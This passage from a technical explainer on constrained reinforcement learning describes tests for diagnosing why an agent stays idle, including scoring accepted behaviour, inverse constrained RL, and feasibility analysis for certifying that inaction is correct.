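Success by a different learner under the same limit shows that a good policy exists, but failure proves little if the two learners share a weakness. Sun and colleagues describe methods that first improve reward and then move the policy back within the limit as often too conservative, so comparing two of those would be a poor check. They also note that methods such as CPO, which search only among policies close to the current one, have no valid update if none of those policies meets the limit. Two such learners starting from the same bad policy could both fail even if a good policy existed elsewhere.

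Changing the cost signal can show in the same way that the rule is not at fault, as long as the engineer still measures the true cost. It would still be unclear whether the old signal was wrong or just hard to learn from, because a signal that gives earlier warning can help even if the old one was accurate.

For an agent trained on stored data, training on wrong rewards can show whether pessimism influences its behavior. This test works best without the written cost limit, because a limit that permits only inaction would also keep the agent idle under every reward.

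The table gives the typical results when only one cause is present. In practice there may be several, so an engineer who fixes one should repeat the quick tests.

| Test | Constraint forbids too much | Cost signal overstates danger | Learner failed | Inaction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing baseline | May exceed the limit | May exceed the limit | Within the limit | Within the limit |
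| Unused cost limit | Little, or limit is zero | Little, or limit is zero | Often a lot | Limit is zero, or reward favours inaction |
| Multiplier's path | Growing or steady | Growing or steady | Falling, or at zero | Steady, or at zero |
| Witness policy | None meets the limit | Meets the true limit but not the recorded one | Does the task within the limit | None exists |
| Looser limit | Return rises | Return rises | Often little change | No gain, or a gain from conduct the designer rejects |
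| Different learner | Still collapses | Still collapses | Does the task | Still collapses |
| Corrected cost signal | Still collapses | Does the task | Usually still collapses | Still collapses |
| Wrong rewards, no cost limit | Behaviour varies | Behaviour varies | Idle under all, if pessimism is the cause | Behaviour varies |
| Scoring accepted behaviour | Over the limit, for events that break the written rule | Over the limit, for events that do not break the rule | Within the limit | No accepted behaviour does the task |

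### Scoring behaviour the designer accepts

Most of these tests compare an agent with the problem as written. A test for misspecification also needs evidence of what the designer wants. The simplest evidence is a set of runs that the designer has watched and accepted, perhaps produced by human operators or an older controller. The engineer applies the cost function to those runs. If their average cost exceeds the limit, the constraint as implemented conflicts with the designer's intention.

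This test doesn't require training an agent, so failed training cannot affect the result. If the recordings exist, it takes little more work than the do-nothing baseline.

Suppose the designer of the two-cell rule watches ten walks to the goal and approves of them all, though each includes six steps right beside the water. Each of those steps breaks the rule and adds a cost of 1, so the average cost is 6 against a limit of 0. The rule therefore forbids conduct that its designer accepts. If the rule had been only to stay out of the water, and each walk had received a cost of 3 for stepping on wet sand, the conflict would come from the cost signal, because those steps did not break the rule.

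When the limit is on average cost, a single run above the limit is little evidence of a conflict. If 25 accepted runs average 40 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 20, the average is nearly four standard errors too high, which is good evidence of a conflict. With only four such runs, the average would be one and a half standard errors too high, which could easily be chance.

A conflict can also mean that the designer approved too readily. A driver who runs a red light usually arrives safely, and someone who sees only the arrival may approve the trip. The designer should look at the moments the rule penalized before deciding whether to change the rule or withdraw the approval.

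Even if the accepted runs stay within the limit, the constraint may still be too loose or measure the wrong thing. The engineer can check by using the constraint to score runs that the designer rejects. For the robot arm whose constraint covers only the gripper, a blow from the elbow would score zero, which shows that the constraint measures the wrong thing.

The labels that Low and Kumar use to train their safety model could serve both purposes. These labels are easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which must be safe and show the task done well.

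### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the constraint itself from accepted behaviour. It usually assumes that the reward is known. If a demonstrator could have earned more reward by taking a shortcut but didn't, the shortcut was probably forbidden.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method on a grid. An agent without constraints takes the direct path to the goal, while the demonstrator goes around. The method marks part of the direct path as forbidden and trains the agent again. The agent then takes another path the demonstrator avoided, the method forbids part of that too, and this repeats until the agent behaves like the demonstrator.

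Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal F}\,\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]\le 0,$$

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and 𝓕 is a set of candidate cost functions. The solution is the policy with the highest return among those that are at least as safe as the demonstrator under every candidate. Their algorithm alternates between training a constrained agent on the current candidate and choosing the candidate that assigns the agent the most cost relative to the demonstrator. They prove that, with enough rounds, one of the resulting constraints yields a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's return and is almost as safe or safer.

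When demonstrations of several tasks are available, the first step is to discard every candidate cost function that gives any demonstrator an expected cost above zero. This applies the same test as scoring accepted behaviour, but to a whole family of constraints instead of one.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, with a speed limit in one experiment and a boundary it could not cross in another. When the candidate constraints were limited to simple ones, such as a straight line across the floor, the learned constraint converged on the true one. With less skilled demonstrators, the learned constraint did not match the true one exactly, but the agent still earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

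#### Why the inferred constraint is often too broad

Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. If a demonstrator crosses a room but detours around the middle, the middle is probably off limits, but the corners may or may not be. A constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do also explains the data perfectly. Kim and colleagues point out that common training methods encourage such constraints. These methods keep some randomness in the agent's actions, so the agent occasionally visits every reachable state, and the algorithm can always separate it from the demonstrator by forbidding the states that only the agent visits.

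In a maze experiment, a robot had to reach one of several goals and was penalized for passing through walls. From demonstrations of a single task, the method inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. An agent trained under that constraint would have had good reason to stay put on those tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them did not help, but training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

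Recovering the constraint exactly would require far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that it takes as many distinct demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and each must behave optimally and be limited by the constraint. A grid of 25 cells with four moves would need 100 demonstrators. They argue that exact recovery is the wrong goal, because an agent only needs the right constraint where it has a reason to go.

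Other researchers reduce the excess in different ways. The survey describes methods that add forbidden states one at a time, starting with those that best explain the demonstrator's detours, and methods that penalise constraints that forbid a lot. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) analyses which parts of a constraint can be learned from safe runs and, under its assumptions, recovers an estimate guaranteed not to forbid too much. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of choosing one. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) reports constraints that are less conservative than those from an earlier method, at the same level of safety.

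*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs no unsafe runs. It uses the demonstrations to model how the machine moves, then uses that model to generate nearby runs with more reward. The method treats these runs as violations, because a good demonstrator would have preferred them if they were allowed. In simulated control tasks, it learned constraints that led to safer behaviour than earlier methods for stored data, while using less data. The inference depends on the demonstrator being close to optimal, so if an operator overlooked a safe shortcut, the method could forbid it.

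Demonstrations also don't show whether the designer wants to ban a behavior or only penalize it. In an example from the survey, a demonstrator takes a long route worth 9 instead of a short one worth 10. A ban on the short route explains this, but so does a penalty of 1.5 for taking it. If the value of the long route later falls to 8, an agent with the penalty takes the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent with the ban still avoids it.

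These biases affect how an engineer should compare an inferred constraint with a written one. If accepted demonstrators pass through a place the written rule forbids, that is strong evidence that the rule is too strict. If the inferred constraint forbids somewhere the written rule allows, the rule may be too loose, but it is just as possible that the demonstrators had no reason to go there.

### Certifying that inaction is correct

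To prove that staying put is right, the engineer has to show that the constraint permits nothing better. *Feasibility analysis* computes the states from which an agent can stay safe indefinitely. The calculation is simple when there are few states and the engineer knows what each action does. The engineer starts with every state that satisfies the constraint, removes any state from which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes.

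Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a row of six cells and its goal is in cell 6. It can step left, step right or stay. Cell 4 is a pit, and cell 3 slopes so steeply that a robot there slides into the pit whatever it does. The calculation first removes cell 4, then cell 3. Cell 2 remains because the robot can stay there. The goal is also safe, but no path through the remaining cells connects it to the start, so no policy can reach it under a limit of zero. If the reward comes only from reaching the goal, staying put is correct.

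If the map had a bridge around the pit, the same search would find it, and following the bridge would be a witness policy. For a small, known problem, the analysis therefore either proves that inaction is optimal under the constraint or finds a better policy. When the limit is above zero, a path that risks a violation may still be allowed if the robot takes it rarely. The engineer can then calculate the highest possible return by solving the CMDP in terms of how often a policy takes each action in each state.

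The certificate covers only the constraint as written. If an island's only route follows the shore, the analysis would correctly certify that staying home is best under the two-cell rule. The designer could still discover that the rule is wrong by scoring the shore walks they accept.

It also assumes that the agent can stay safe from its starting state. A car stopped in a fast lane is already in danger. Ganai and colleagues train agents in that position to return to safety with the least total violation. They criticise an earlier method for penalising only the worst violation, because an agent could then commit any number of smaller ones without further penalty.

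#### Chance, size and learned estimates

In an environment with chance events, almost every state may carry some risk, and requiring a risk of exactly zero would rule out nearly everything. Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with the probability φ that a policy will ever violate the constraint. For a state s, they calculate it from the states s′ that may follow:

$$\phi^{\pi}(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1[s\text{ is unsafe}],\;\mathbb E\,\phi^{\pi}(s')\big\}.$$

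The probability is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals its average over the next states. An engineer who wants to certify inaction under a limit on this probability needs to know the lowest risk among all policies that do the task. That risk may be far higher than the risk of the safest policy overall.

Exact calculation becomes impossible for larger machines. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion states. Engineers often use control barrier functions instead, but these tend to identify only part of the region where safety is possible. This is acceptable for keeping a robot safe, since the robot only avoids some harmless places, but it can't certify inaction because the missing part might contain a safe route. A certificate requires a region that is either exact or larger than the true one.

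Another option is to learn the estimate from experience, but a frozen agent doesn't gather the experience needed. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's feasible region as the states from which that policy will never violate the constraint. For a robot that never moves, this region can include every safe cell on the map, so it doesn't show whether walking anywhere is safe.

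Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the bound on the error of such estimates grows as a policy becomes safer. They estimate the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ at 0.99, a violation 100 steps away contributes 0.37, while one 500 steps away contributes only 0.007. Safer policies therefore give a fainter signal, and their data contain fewer violations. To address this, they train a second policy to seek violations while staying close to the first. Once more than 95% of the visited states appear feasible, the second policy collects half of the data, and the method corrects for the difference between the two policies. Of the methods they compared on Safety-Gymnasium, this one had the fewest violations, with returns close to the best. An engineer could use the same approach to investigate a frozen agent in a simulator,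 but on a real robot it would cause the accidents that the constraint is supposed to prevent.
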